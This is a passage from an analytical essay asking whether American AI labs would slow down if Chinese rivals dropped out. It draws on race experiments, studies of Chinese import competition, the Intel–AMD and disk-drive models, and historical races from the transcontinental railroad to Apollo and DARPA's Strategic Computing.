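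Most importantly for the question of China, no player raced alone. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the level of risk but always included one rival. If Pham and colleagues' payoff formula is extended to a single company, a player who cared only about points would always play safe in a nine-round race. Each unsafe move would earn one extra point but add about 1.4 points to expected losses, even at the lowest risk level. Nobody has tested whether real people would do the same.

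### Rivals with a nationality

Neither race experiment labelled a rival as foreign or domestic. The human players read only that the competitor represented a different company.

The closest thing to a laboratory test of this question is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI in which teams represent the United States, China and technology companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report facilitators' observations from 43 games over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable, and corporate and national interests were hard to align. But the observations don't come from a controlled comparison, so they cannot show how the American players would have behaved without a Chinese team.

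Other studies mention China but do not involve a race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey experiment on how Americans respond to messages about an arms race with China. It measures opinions, not choices made under competition. The forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller test, in which 42 people from a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. Imagining this may have raised their estimates, but with so few people the result could easily be chance.

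A better experiment would put American volunteers in races of four, with three starting level and the fourth several steps behind. The fourth player would be in China in some races and in the United States in others, and the organisers would tell the other three which. The remaining races would have no fourth player. The rewards for safe and unsafe moves would stay the same in every version, and a setback would hit everyone. The experiment would measure how often the three leading players chose unsafe moves. If they did so as often without a fourth player as with one in China, a trailing foreign rival would not be driving their choices.

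Such an experiment would have to be large. The gap of about eight points between the 10% and 60% versions was barely statistically significant with roughly 100 players in each. Researchers would need more than 500 players per version to have a good chance of detecting a gap half that size, and still more because players in the same race influence one another.

The three leading players could also vote, before the race began, on a rule requiring all three to play safe. In some races the rule would bind the fourth, Chinese player too. If the contest arithmetic predicts behaviour well, the leaders would play much the same with or without the Chinese player, but would vote for the rule less often when it did not bind that player.

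## Studies of other industries that gained or lost foreign rivals

Companies have gained foreign rivals many times, and in the largest recent case the rivals were Chinese. China's share of all imports to the United States and twelve European countries rose from 5.7% in 2000 to 12.4% in 2007. Some industries, such as toys and furniture, faced many Chinese imports while others faced few, so economists can compare how much firms in each invented afterwards. There is less evidence on firms that lost a rival, and most of it comes from simulations.

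### Chinese goods in Europe

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2015) followed firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, its firms took out about 3.2% more patents. They also had more computers per worker and became more productive.

That correlation could be misleading, because Chinese exporters may find it harder to break into industries that are inventive for other reasons. Bloom and colleagues looked at textiles and clothing, where Europe had to drop its import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas dated from the 1950s and covered products unevenly, including all women's dresses, for example, but only 5% of men's trousers. Chinese imports of the affected products then rose by 240% on average. Patents grew faster in the industries that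 lost the most protection, and the estimated effect of Chinese imports on patents was almost six times the estimate for all industries.

Bloom and colleagues credit Chinese competition with about 14% of the growth in European patents per worker between 2000 and 2007. A little over a third of that share came from firms patenting more. The rest came from low-tech firms shrinking or closing, which left more of the workforce in firms that already held many patents.

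Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, re-analysed the data and concluded that the patent result does not hold up. Many firms had no patents in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so Bloom and colleagues added one to every firm's count before calculating growth rates. Between 2000 and 2005, average patents fell by 94% both at the textile firms in the industries most exposed to China (from 0.72 to 0.042) and at less exposed textile firms (from 1.97 to 0.11). Both averages fell so far because many recent applications were probably still pending when Bloom and colleagues collected the data. After adding one to every figure, the falls become 39% and 63%, so patenting appears to have fallen much less at the exposed firms.

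Bloom and colleagues had checked their result with a method that can handle zeros, but a coding error left the extra one in the patent counts. Campbell and Mau corrected the error and found no significant effect. When they ran the check exactly as Bloom and colleagues had described it, the effect was significantly negative, but that version does not control for differences between industries. The safest reading is that Chinese competition had no detectable effect on European patents. Campbell and Mau did not challenge the findings on computers and productivity.

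### Chinese goods in America

American firms patented less when Chinese competition grew. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched more than 170,000 patents to 6,081 listed companies and compared industries between 1991 and 2007. American industries already in trouble might have attracted more imports, so the researchers predicted each industry's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries.

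For each extra percentage point of the American market that Chinese imports took, firms cut research spending by about 1% and patented about 1.4% less. Sales, staff and investment shrank by similar proportions, so firms seem to have done less research mainly because they had become smaller. An industry one standard deviation more exposed to these imports than another patented roughly 10 to 15% less. Universities and government bodies did not cut back in the same technologies, which suggests that the decline was not due to a lack of new ideas.

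Autor and colleagues found that Chinese imports had almost no effect on patenting when they ignored earlier trends in two industries, and a clear negative effect when they allowed for them. Patents on computers boomed and patents on chemicals stagnated long before Chinese imports arrived, and China later exported many computers and few chemicals. Allowing for these trends is reasonable because both began before 1991.

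Chinese competition reduced patenting mostly at weaker firms. Companies with less capital per worker than their industry's average lost about 2.4% of their patents for each point of Chinese imports, while companies with more capital lost almost none. Less profitable firms also did worse than profitable ones, though that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI and Google resemble the stronger firms, whose patenting changed little with Chinese competition.

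### Which kind of rival China is

Autor and colleagues, who accepted the European result, suggested that the inverted U could explain why Europe and America differed. American industries have wider gaps between leading and lagging firms, so more of their firms may have been too far behind for competition to spur them on. They also noted that Europe's trade with China was more balanced, which may have made the shock milder. Campbell and Mau's corrections make the difference between Europe and America smaller.

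The inverted U can also explain either result after the fact. If more competition increases patents, an economist can say the industry was on the rising side of the curve, and if it reduces them, on the falling side. The explanation is informative only when someone measures the industry's position beforehand. Autor and colleagues partly do this by comparing weak and strong firms.

Bloom and colleagues also examined imports from rich countries and found no significant effect on European innovation. They suggest that cheap goods from a poor country make simple products unprofitable and push firms to develop better ones. Imports from a rich country compete with the better products too, which reduces the reward for developing them. Chinese AI labs offer models that are only months behind the best American ones, so they are more like rich-country competitors than makers of cheap, simple goods.

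### Intel without AMD

Economists have estimated what would have happened in the PC processor market if AMD, a strong rival to Intel, had never existed. AMD is American, and the two companies together had 95% of the market, so removing AMD is a much bigger change than removing one AI lab of five or more.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, modeled the processor market, with Intel and AMD choosing prices and research spending every quarter and customers deciding whether to upgrade. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the actual prices, market shares and rates of improvement from 1993 to 2004, then ran it without AMD. In that run, Intel's processors improved 4.2% faster. Actual processors doubled in speed about every 21 months, so a doubling would have taken a little over 20 months at the faster rate.

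Without AMD, Intel would have improved its processors faster, even though the replacement effect should make a monopolist slower to improve its products. Processors don't wear out, so someone whose three-year-old computer still works will buy another only if the new one is noticeably better, and 82% of PC purchases in 2004 were replacements. Intel would still have had to compete with every chip it had already sold. It could also have charged about 50% more, so it would have earned more from each upgrade. Customers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year despite the faster progress.

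Research spending in the simulation averaged $1.67 billion a quarter without AMD, compared with $830 million for Intel and AMD combined when they competed. Doubling the spending increased the pace of innovation by 4.2%, so an AI lab's budget could change by much more than its pace.

Goettler and Gordon found that the result reverses, and competition speeds up innovation, if enough first-time buyers keep arriving, because a monopolist can then sell to them without improving the product much. It also reverses if customers care a great deal about quality and little about price. Both conditions describe AI better than they describe PCs in 2004, since labs are still signing up people who have never paid for AI, and companies pay more for models that write better code.

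How easily companies can copy each other also affects how fast they innovate. One set of simulations compared a monopolist with two equally strong companies. When the two could copy each other as easily as Intel and AMD did, the monopolist innovated about 25% faster than they did. When copying was only 40% as easy, the two companies innovated 11% faster than the monopolist. With no copying, one company eventually fell so far behind that it gave up, and the leader then slowed down. This supports the idea that a company with a long lead slows down, but only when no other rival is close.

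These results come from a model, and nobody has observed the processor market without AMD. Goettler and Gordon also assume that Intel would have faced the same customers and technology on its own. Their estimate is more useful for explaining when a monopolist keeps innovating than for making forecasts accurate to within a few per cent.

### Disk drives without foreign makers

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) simulates the removal of foreign rivals in the hard disk industry from 1981 to 1998, when manufacturers had to decide whether and when to switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami estimated what the switch cost each kind of firm and what it earned, then modeled a trade ban under which American firms could sell drives only in the United States and foreign firms only elsewhere.

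Under the ban, American firms' spending on the switch fell 31%, from $18 billion to $12.4 billion. Their profits from making drives nearly tripled, while American customers' benefit from the drives fell by about 14%. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that American labs would invest less without China, because the ban also took away American firms' foreign customers, and Igami attributes part of the fall in innovation to the smaller market. American AI labs would not lose European customers if Chinese labs disappeared.

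The figure also measures how many firms paid to switch, not how soon the new drives appeared. In another of Igami's simulations, a patent announced in advance let only the earliest adopters make the new drives. Worldwide spending on the switch fell by 65%, but every firm that switched did so in the first year.

Rivalry did hurry individual firms. Established manufacturers were slower than newcomers to switch to the new drives, although switching cost them less than half as much. About half of this lag came from reluctance to undercut their own older drives. When Igami assumed that firms ignored the chance to get in before their rivals, the lag grew by 59%. The hurry was brief. The chance that an established firm would switch in a given year reached 37% just before demand took off in 1988, then fell to 1% once about a dozen firms were making the new drives. If AI labs behave the same way,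 losing a rival would matter most just before a big new market opens.

### How many rivals are enough

Aghion and colleagues, who found the inverted U in British patents, measured competition by profit margins, with thinner margins indicating stronger competition. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi repeated the test on American manufacturers and found instead that patents fell slightly as competition rose. Hashmi attributed the difference to British firms being more evenly matched than American ones.

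Goettler and Gordon tested Aghion and colleagues' theory in their own model. When they replaced durable processors with a product that customers had to buy again each time, stronger competition made evenly matched firms innovate more and laggards less, as the theory predicts. But total innovation did not fall at high levels of competition, because the leader kept innovating, which it has no reason to do in Aghion and colleagues' model. Leading AI labs also keep innovating, so the falling side of the curve is a poor guide to their behavior.

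Margins also don't show what happens when the number of firms changes, which Igami and Uetake (2016) studied in the disk drive industry as it shrank from about a dozen global manufacturers to three over twenty years. They estimated that beyond a certain number of firms, adding or removing one makes little difference to innovation. In their 2016 draft, they recommended that regulators block mergers once five or fewer firms remain, but they later changed that to three or fewer. Both thresholds are based on prices and the cost of keeping struggling firms alive, as well as innovation. If AI resembles disk drives, losing Chinese rivals while four or five American labs remain would barely change the pace of innovation.

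### What carries over to AI

| Study | Change in competition | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | China's share of an industry's imports rises by 10 points | European patents up 3.2%, but no detectable effect after corrections |
| Autor and colleagues | Exposure to Chinese imports is one standard deviation higher | American patents down 10–15% |
| Goettler and Gordon | Intel has no AMD to compete with | Processors improve 4.2% faster |
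| Igami | American and foreign disk drive makers lose access to each other's markets | American spending on new drives down 31% |

The trade studies concern foreign goods that took sales from domestic firms, which then had less money for research. American and Chinese AI labs sell mostly in their home markets, and Chinese models reach American customers largely as free downloads. An American lab that lost its Chinese rivals would therefore gain fewer sales than a furniture maker would if Chinese furniture vanished. Downloaded models also last, as processors do, so if every Chinese lab closed, American companies could keep running the Chinese models they already had, and American labs would still have to offer better ones.

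Manufacturers also pay for research mostly out of their earnings, so research fell along with sales in Autor and colleagues' data. AI labs spend much of their money before they earn revenue, and that money comes from investors. Extra income from customers who used to choose Chinese models might have little effect on budgets that depend on what investors expect of the labs in five years.

Copying is much faster in AI than in manufacturing. European firms' patenting responded most strongly about three years after Chinese imports arrived, whereas Chinese labs have matched American models within months. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, easier copying can make competition slow innovation instead of speeding it up, but nobody has estimated whether copying among AI labs is easy enough to have that effect.

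Goettler and Gordon's simulations of copying give a rough guide to pace. When one of two equal companies disappears, the results range from a 10% slowdown to a speed-up of about 43%. The 43% applies to companies that cannot copy each other at all, which is not true of AI labs. Losing one weaker rival among five or six should have a smaller effect, and Autor and colleagues' finding that strong firms hardly reacted also suggests a small one. Igami's 31% is the only estimate of a large fall, but it measures spending and includes the loss of export markets. A small change in either direction is therefore more plausible than a large one. Even with a 10% slowdown, a year's progress would take only a little over 13 months.

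None of these economists measured how long firms tested their products before selling them. A lab that invented at the same speed but spent two more months on safety tests would look the same in patent data as one that had changed nothing.

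## Technology races in history without a foreign rival

Histories of individual races often show where firms cut corners, which patent counts don't. Americans have raced one another, with little or no foreign competition, to build a transcontinental railroad, control the web browser and sequence the human genome. The American government has also run crash programmes to build the atomic bomb, land on the Moon and, in the 1980s, develop machine intelligence, each against a foreign rival that later dropped out or fell behind. If American AI labs lost their Chinese rivals, they would at first resemble those programmes just after losing theirs, and later the companies that raced at home.

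### A railroad paid for by the mile

In 1862 Congress authorised two companies to build a railroad between the Missouri River and California, with the Union Pacific building west and the Central Pacific building east from Sacramento. The government lent them bonds worth $16,000 a mile on flat ground, $32,000 on the high country between the mountain ranges and $48,000 in the mountains. From 1864 it also gave them 12,800 acres of land per mile.

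At first, the law let the Central Pacific build no more than 150 miles beyond the California border, so it and the Union Pacific were not quite racing. In July 1866 Congress removed that limit and told both companies to keep building until they met, so each mile one company laid now meant a mile less of bonds and land for the other. The Union Pacific laid about 260 miles of track in 1866, 240 in 1867 and 425 in 1868. The Central Pacific, which had spent years cutting tunnels through the Sierra Nevada, laid about 360 miles in 1868, and in April 1869 its crews laid ten miles in one day.

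The rivalry doesn't fully explain how quickly the companies built. The end of the Civil War had freed men and iron, the Central Pacific had come down from the mountains into open desert, and a company paid by the mile has reason to build quickly even without a rival. The duplicate grading in Utah is better evidence of racing, because it made sense only if there was a rival. The two companies' grading crews passed each other and kept going, preparing more than 200 miles of parallel roadbed when only one line was needed.

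Both companies cut corners. The Union Pacific laid rails on frozen ground in the winter of 1868–69 and built timber trestles that it soon had to replace. The Central Pacific kept its mostly Chinese workforce tunnelling through winters when avalanches killed men in their camps.

Congress, which was funding both railroad companies, ended their race. In April 1869, the night before Congress was due to decide where the lines should meet, the companies agreed on a meeting point. Congress approved the deal and let the president withhold bonds until inspectors were satisfied with the track. The lines joined on 10 May 1869, seven years before the legal deadline.

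### Netscape against Microsoft

Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994. In May 1995, Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, warned his executives that programs might someday run inside the browser, which would make customers care less about which operating system they had. Microsoft released Internet Explorer three months later and gave it away.

| Netscape | Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Navigator 1.0, December 1994 | Internet Explorer 1, August 1995 |
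| Navigator 2.0, March 1996 | Internet Explorer 2, November 1995 |
| Navigator 3.0, August 1996 | Internet Explorer 3, August 1996 |
| Communicator 4.0, June 1997 | Internet Explorer 4, September 1997 |
| Netscape 6, November 2000 | Internet Explorer 5, March 1999 |
| | Internet Explorer 6, August 2001 |
| | Internet Explorer 7, October 2006 |

Microsoft and Netscape released the third versions of their browsers within a week of each other. In the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the judge found that the company had increased its Internet Explorer developers from five or six in early 1995 to more than a thousand in 1999, and was spending over $100 million a year on a browser it gave away. Microsoft was protecting Windows, much as the monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's theory pays to keep a newcomer out.

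Security suffered early. People were already typing credit card numbers into Navigator in September 1995, when two Berkeley graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, showed that it generated its encryption keys partly from the time of day, so an eavesdropper could work out a key in under a minute.

AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998, and by 2002 Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market. Microsoft then almost stopped developing the browser. The gap between main versions grew from nine months in 1996 to 62 months between versions 6 and 7. Microsoft announced version 7 in February 2005, three months after the release of Firefox 1.0, a rival browser descended from code that Netscape had made public. Some of the delay had other causes, since Microsoft had moved many programmers to fixing security holes in Windows and building the next version of Windows. Still, this is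 the clearest case in this section of a winner slowing down because it had no rivals left.

Microsoft earned nothing directly from a new version of its free browser, whereas the Intel in Goettler and Gordon's simulation had upgrades to sell. An AI lab that charges by subscription or by use has more reason to keep improving its models than Microsoft had to improve its browser.

The slower pace did not make Internet Explorer safer. In 2004 the US government's computer emergency team listed switching to another browser among the ways to avoid one of Internet Explorer's serious flaws. Microsoft had used the time for other products, and a dominant AI lab might likewise not use its lead to improve safety.

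### Celera against the public genome project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort, began in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and a target date of 2005. American government agencies paid for most of it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for almost a third of the sequencing. Laboratories in Japan, France, Germany and China did the remaining sequencing. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines, announced an American company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the money.

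Within days the Wellcome Trust doubled its funding. That autumn the public project brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. Both sides were also getting better equipment, and Perkin-Elmer was selling the same new machines to its competitors. Better machines alone don't explain why the public project switched from finishing each stretch of the genome properly to publishing a rough version first.

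The draft left out about a tenth of the human genome and had roughly 150,000 gaps, and the order of many fragments was uncertain. In May 2000, Ari Patrinos of the US Department of Energy invited Craig Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public project, to his house and helped them agree on a truce. They announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June.

Celera then struggled to sell data that scientists could get elsewhere for free. Venter left in January 2002, and the company turned to developing drugs. The public project kept its funding and continued without a rival. In April 2003, more than two years ahead of the original date, it published a version of the genome with about 400 gaps. The scientists had fixed what they skimped on in the rough draft, and the draft's flaws had harmed nobody before then. A hurried AI release might not be as easy to fix.

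### The bomb after Germany

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, began because scientists feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany was making little effort. According to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942, mainly because a bomb would take three or four years and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that by that summer the British had a clue that German research was small-scale. An informant at the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor, had told them that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, one of them an academic institute. The British did not pass this on to the Americans.

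Better evidence came in November 1944, eight months before the first American bomb test. The Alsos Mission, an Allied intelligence unit that followed the armies into Europe, captured documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, as concluding that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

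Those eight months come close to the experiment that nobody can run on AI labs, because the rival was gone, the product wasn't finished, and the people building it knew that it was dangerous. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, and a reader's comment there gives monthly spending from the project's official history. The government spent an average of $85 million a month from April to November 1944 and $61 million a month from December to the following July. The drop isn't clear evidence of a slowdown, because spending had already peaked in August, before the Strasbourg discovery, and the factories that took most of the money were largely built. The government spent more than a fifth of the project's total cost after the Americans knew there was no German bomb. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered,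 spending rose from $48 million to $69 million.

Success was not certain enough to explain why the Manhattan Project carried on. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes serious problems in the summer of 1944 at all the main plants for making uranium and plutonium.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He quit because Germany had abandoned its own project, and sailed for England on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were happy to let someone else decide how to use their work.

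Rotblat wrote this forty years later, and security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving with colleagues, so the list relies on his memory of scattered conversations. But the CERN Courier also reports that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to go on, even though it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Japan was a target rather than a rival in building the bomb, so the staff's reasons for continuing after the race ended had little to do with competition.

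Most of those who objected were against using the bomb. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told the Academy of Achievement that, after Germany's surrender, a committee under James Franck recommended showing Japanese observers an explosion on an uninhabited island. In July 1945, the month the bomb was tested, Leo Szilárd, who had helped start the bomb project, gathered some 70 signatures for a petition asking that the bomb not be used unless Japan had refused to surrender.

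A new rival was also taking Germany's place. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's view that the target shifted gradually from Germany to Japan, and that the scientists who later objected did so more because the project's goal had changed than because they had changed their minds.

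The programme shrank after August 1945. Monthly spending fell by more than half that November and averaged $23 million in 1946, while Congress argued about who should control atomic energy. The United States then had the world's only atomic bombs and expected to keep its monopoly for years. According to Houghton, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, almost four years earlier than American security experts had expected. Five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. This fits the idea that state programmes slow down without a close rival and speed up when one appears. But the end of the war could also explain the cuts, and Wellerstein's figures show employment rising again by late 1946, long before the Soviet test.

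Belfield argues that the fear of Germany mattered most at the beginning. Without it, scientists would not have pressed for a crash programme, and Belfield thinks the bomb might have come perhaps a decade later. Nobody can check that, and the Soviet Union might have built one first. But it would explain why learning in 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb made so little difference. By then the factories existed, and finishing the bomb cost much less than starting it had. American AI labs are also well past the start, so losing their foreign rivals may not slow them much either.

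### After the Moon

President Kennedy chose the Moon because of the Soviet Union. In April 1961 he asked for a "space program which promises dramatic results in which we could win", according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Dreier (2026) shows in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that spending on Apollo, the landing programme, rose tenfold within a few years. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. NASA received about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

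NASA's funding kept falling after the Moon landings began. Its appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal year 1965, were below $4 billion in 1969 and 1970, and then fell to $3.3 billion, more than a third below the peak even before inflation. In 1970 NASA cancelled Apollo 18, 19 and 20. *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, calls the warming of relations with the Soviet Union "probably the biggest reason" for Apollo's decline.

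The dates don't fit that explanation well, because most of the decline came too early. Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, when the Soviet Union still seemed a serious competitor. A Soviet spacecraft carrying tortoises flew round the Moon as late as September 1968. The Planetary Society points out that development projects normally cost most before they fly, because engineers have to design and build the equipment first. Production of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, ended in August 1968, according to *On this day in space! Aug. 1, 1968*.

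The Vietnam War caused the rest of the early cuts to the space budget. The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter* interviews Charles Schultze, President Johnson's budget director from 1965 to 1968. Johnson wanted a tax rise to pay for the war, Congress demanded spending cuts in return, and Schultze looked for about $2.5 billion in savings. In 1966 and again in 1967, he suggested delaying the Moon landing into the 1970s. Johnson reluctantly accepted cuts but refused to give up the date. Schultze remembers the landing itself as a goal set "in concrete" and the end-of-decade deadline as set in softer concrete. Spending then fell below what Schultze had asked for, and Apollo 11 still landed on time, so a shrinking budget need not mean a slower programme.

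For fiscal year 1968, Congress cut Apollo by 2% and space science by 22%, and it abolished Voyager, a planned mission to Mars (unrelated to the later probes of that name), according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. The race to the Moon protected Apollo, but rivalry with Russia did not protect the whole space program. Time reported an eminent space scientist's warning that America was abandoning the planets to Russia, and Congress kept cutting.

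Better relations with the Soviets probably mattered more for what followed the Moon landing. In September 1969 a panel that included the vice president proposed bases on and around the Moon and a landing on Mars, with the most ambitious version costing $8 billion a year by 1976. The proposal attracted little support. America had already won the race to the Moon, so supporters could no longer argue that the Soviets would get there first. But the public had also lost interest, and the country faced inflation and the expense of a war. Because the Moon landing achieved the goal and beat the rival at the same time, and the budget was also tight, we can't tell from this case how much each factor mattered.

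A foreign rival evidently doesn't guarantee a crash programme. China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, and American politicians often bring this up. Yet Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, has cost about $6 billion a year since 2017, compared with roughly $42 billion a year in today's money for Apollo at its peak.

### Strategic Computing and Japan

In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and work out what their users wanted. The next year DARPA, the American military's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent an extra $1 billion over ten years on chips, computer designs and artificial intelligence. According to a trade-press report reproduced in Newman (1984), *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, the Pentagon wanted to raise the initiative's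 yearly budget from $50 million to $95 million almost at once.

DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with critical problems in defence. Roland and Shiman (2002), in a history also titled *Strategic Computing*, which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describe how the agency's director, Robert Cooper, tied the plan to both President Reagan's military build-up and worries in Congress about Japan. They also mention researchers who simply believed the technology was ready. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, says more bluntly that DARPA used the spectre of the Japanese project to lobby for money. Some of the AI labs' lobbying over China could be described the same way.

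DARPA cut its AI work about five years before the Japanese project failed, which suggests that the Japanese threat had not sustained its funding. Around 1987 the head of its computing office, Jack Schwartz, prepared to end contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, two companies building general-purpose "expert systems", programs that reason from handwritten rules. DARPA had promised systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The faster computers arrived, but the programs could not take advantage of them.

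Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992 after spending $400 million. The government offered to give the software away to anybody, including foreigners, according to a *New York Times* story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. By then DARPA had moved on to "high performance computing", which kept the successful research on linking many processors together and dropped the promise of thinking machines. Japan was already starting another programme, Real World Computing. So the rival did not really disappear in 1992, and the American cuts came from technical failure.

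Japan's role was to help secure the funding. Investors in today's AI labs would notice a technical failure at least as quickly as Schwartz did.

### Does money leave with the rival?

The US missile buildup of the 1960s is a strong counterexample to the rule these histories suggest, that governments lose interest once a foreign rival fades while companies keep racing each other. In the late 1950s, American officials believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Belfield recounts that a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. The US government kept building anyway and had more than a thousand by 1967.

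| Race | What happened to the rival | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | AOL bought Netscape, 1998–99 | Five years between main versions after 2001 |
| Human Genome Project | Celera turned to drugs, 2002 | Scientists finished ahead of schedule in 2003 |
| Atomic bomb | Allies found no German bomb, 1944 | Work continued until Japan's surrender, then shrank |
| Long-range missiles | Soviet lead proved imaginary, 1961 | American force grew about 25-fold in six years |
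| Apollo | America landed first, 1969 | Three landings cancelled |
| Strategic Computing | Japan's project ended, 1992 | AI contracts had ended years earlier |

Only Apollo fits the rule about governments reasonably well, and it had already met its goal. Microsoft and Celera both break the rule about companies, though in different ways. Celera stopped sequencing once it could no longer sell the results. A few famous cases can't settle the question, particularly because people tend to remember the races that someone finished.

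A funder's unmet goals are a better predictor of whether work continued than whether the funder was a government. Washington wanted to end the war with Japan, so it kept funding the bomb. Biologists wanted an accurate genome, and the agencies kept funding that work. Microsoft mainly wanted to protect Windows from Netscape, and it had done so by 1999. Congress had promised to land a man on the Moon but had not promised to build a base there.

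Of the other explanations, momentum looks weaker than people often suppose. The half-built bomb factories are its best example, but NASA had 35,000 staff, contractors in many states and a working rocket, and still lost funding. Wartime spending had mixed effects, since the war with Japan kept the bomb project going while the war in Vietnam took money from space. The arrival of a new rival is harder to dismiss, because the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the rival in Groves's mind before the Germans surrendered. People who have organised their work around a race seem to find another opponent easily, and American AI labs would too.

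If China dropped out of the race, US labs would still have other reasons to hurry, and none has a product with nine-tenths of its market, as Microsoft did in 2001. The railroads and the browsers up to 1998 suggest that rivalry between two American companies is enough to make both hurry and cut corners. These cases can't show how much more a foreign rival would speed companies up, because none of them had strong foreign and domestic competitors at the same time.

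The domestic races give more reason to think that rivals could agree to slow down. The railroad companies made a deal when Congress was about to impose one, and Patrinos needed only to get Venter and Collins to his house. Kennedy sought an agreement with a foreign rival in September 1963, when he proposed a joint Moon expedition to the United Nations. The Soviet government did not take up the proposal, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Only in 1972, after the race was over, did the two countries sign an agreement to dock their spacecraft in orbit. But the American truces also came late. The railroad companies' tracks were within weeks of meeting when they made their deal, and Venter and Collins had almost finished their drafts by the time they made theirs.

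## How US labs behaved before 2023

US AI labs had no strong foreign rival from 2010 to early 2023. The leading developers were American or, in the case of London's DeepMind, American-owned for most of that time, and they competed mainly with one another. If US labs hurry because of Chinese competition, we would expect them to have moved more slowly in those years.

### Whether Chinese labs counted

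The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) says Americans began talking about a race with China to AGI when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Washington was already worried about China. In March 2021, a commission created by Congress delivered its final report on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission (The Washington Times, 2021). In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and said that America must win the competition.

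But Schmidt and Work urged the government to hurry. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, money for chip factories and a Defense Department ready for AI by 2025, and they complained that officials, rather than companies, were slow. Altman was also asking for public money when he warned intelligence officials about China in 2017.

By some measures, Chinese labs were not far behind US labs. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, an English-language test, in July 2021. That October, the server maker Inspur finished Yuan 1.0, which took about 12% more computing power to train than OpenAI's GPT-3. But GPT-3 was 17 months old by then, and six months later Google published PaLM, which took roughly six times as much as Yuan 1.0. Some Chinese teams also ran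 short of computing power. Alibaba planned to train one model for 120 days but stopped after 35.

The Chinese release most likely to alarm Americans was Wu Dao 2.0, which the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in the summer of 2021. Reporters described it as the largest language model ever trained, with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao found that it was a family of separate models, and that no paper clearly described the largest one. American companies didn't rush out products in response. OpenAI kept its waiting list for GPT-3 until that November, and Google didn't release its chatbot to the public for another year and a half.

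The gap in computing power then widened. Epoch AI estimates that from late 2021 the computing power behind leading Chinese language models grew 2.9-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. At those rates the gap would have grown by roughly three-quarters between October 2021 and the launch of ChatGPT. So Chinese labs were capable followers, and it is reasonable to assume they had little influence on American companies' commercial decisions in this period.

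### Founded to beat Google

DeepMind came closest to having no rivals. When it started, hardly any other company said it was trying to build AGI, and DeepMind was short of money rather than time. Google bought it in January 2014, after Facebook had also shown interest, and DeepMind's founders got Google to promise not to use their technology for weapons.

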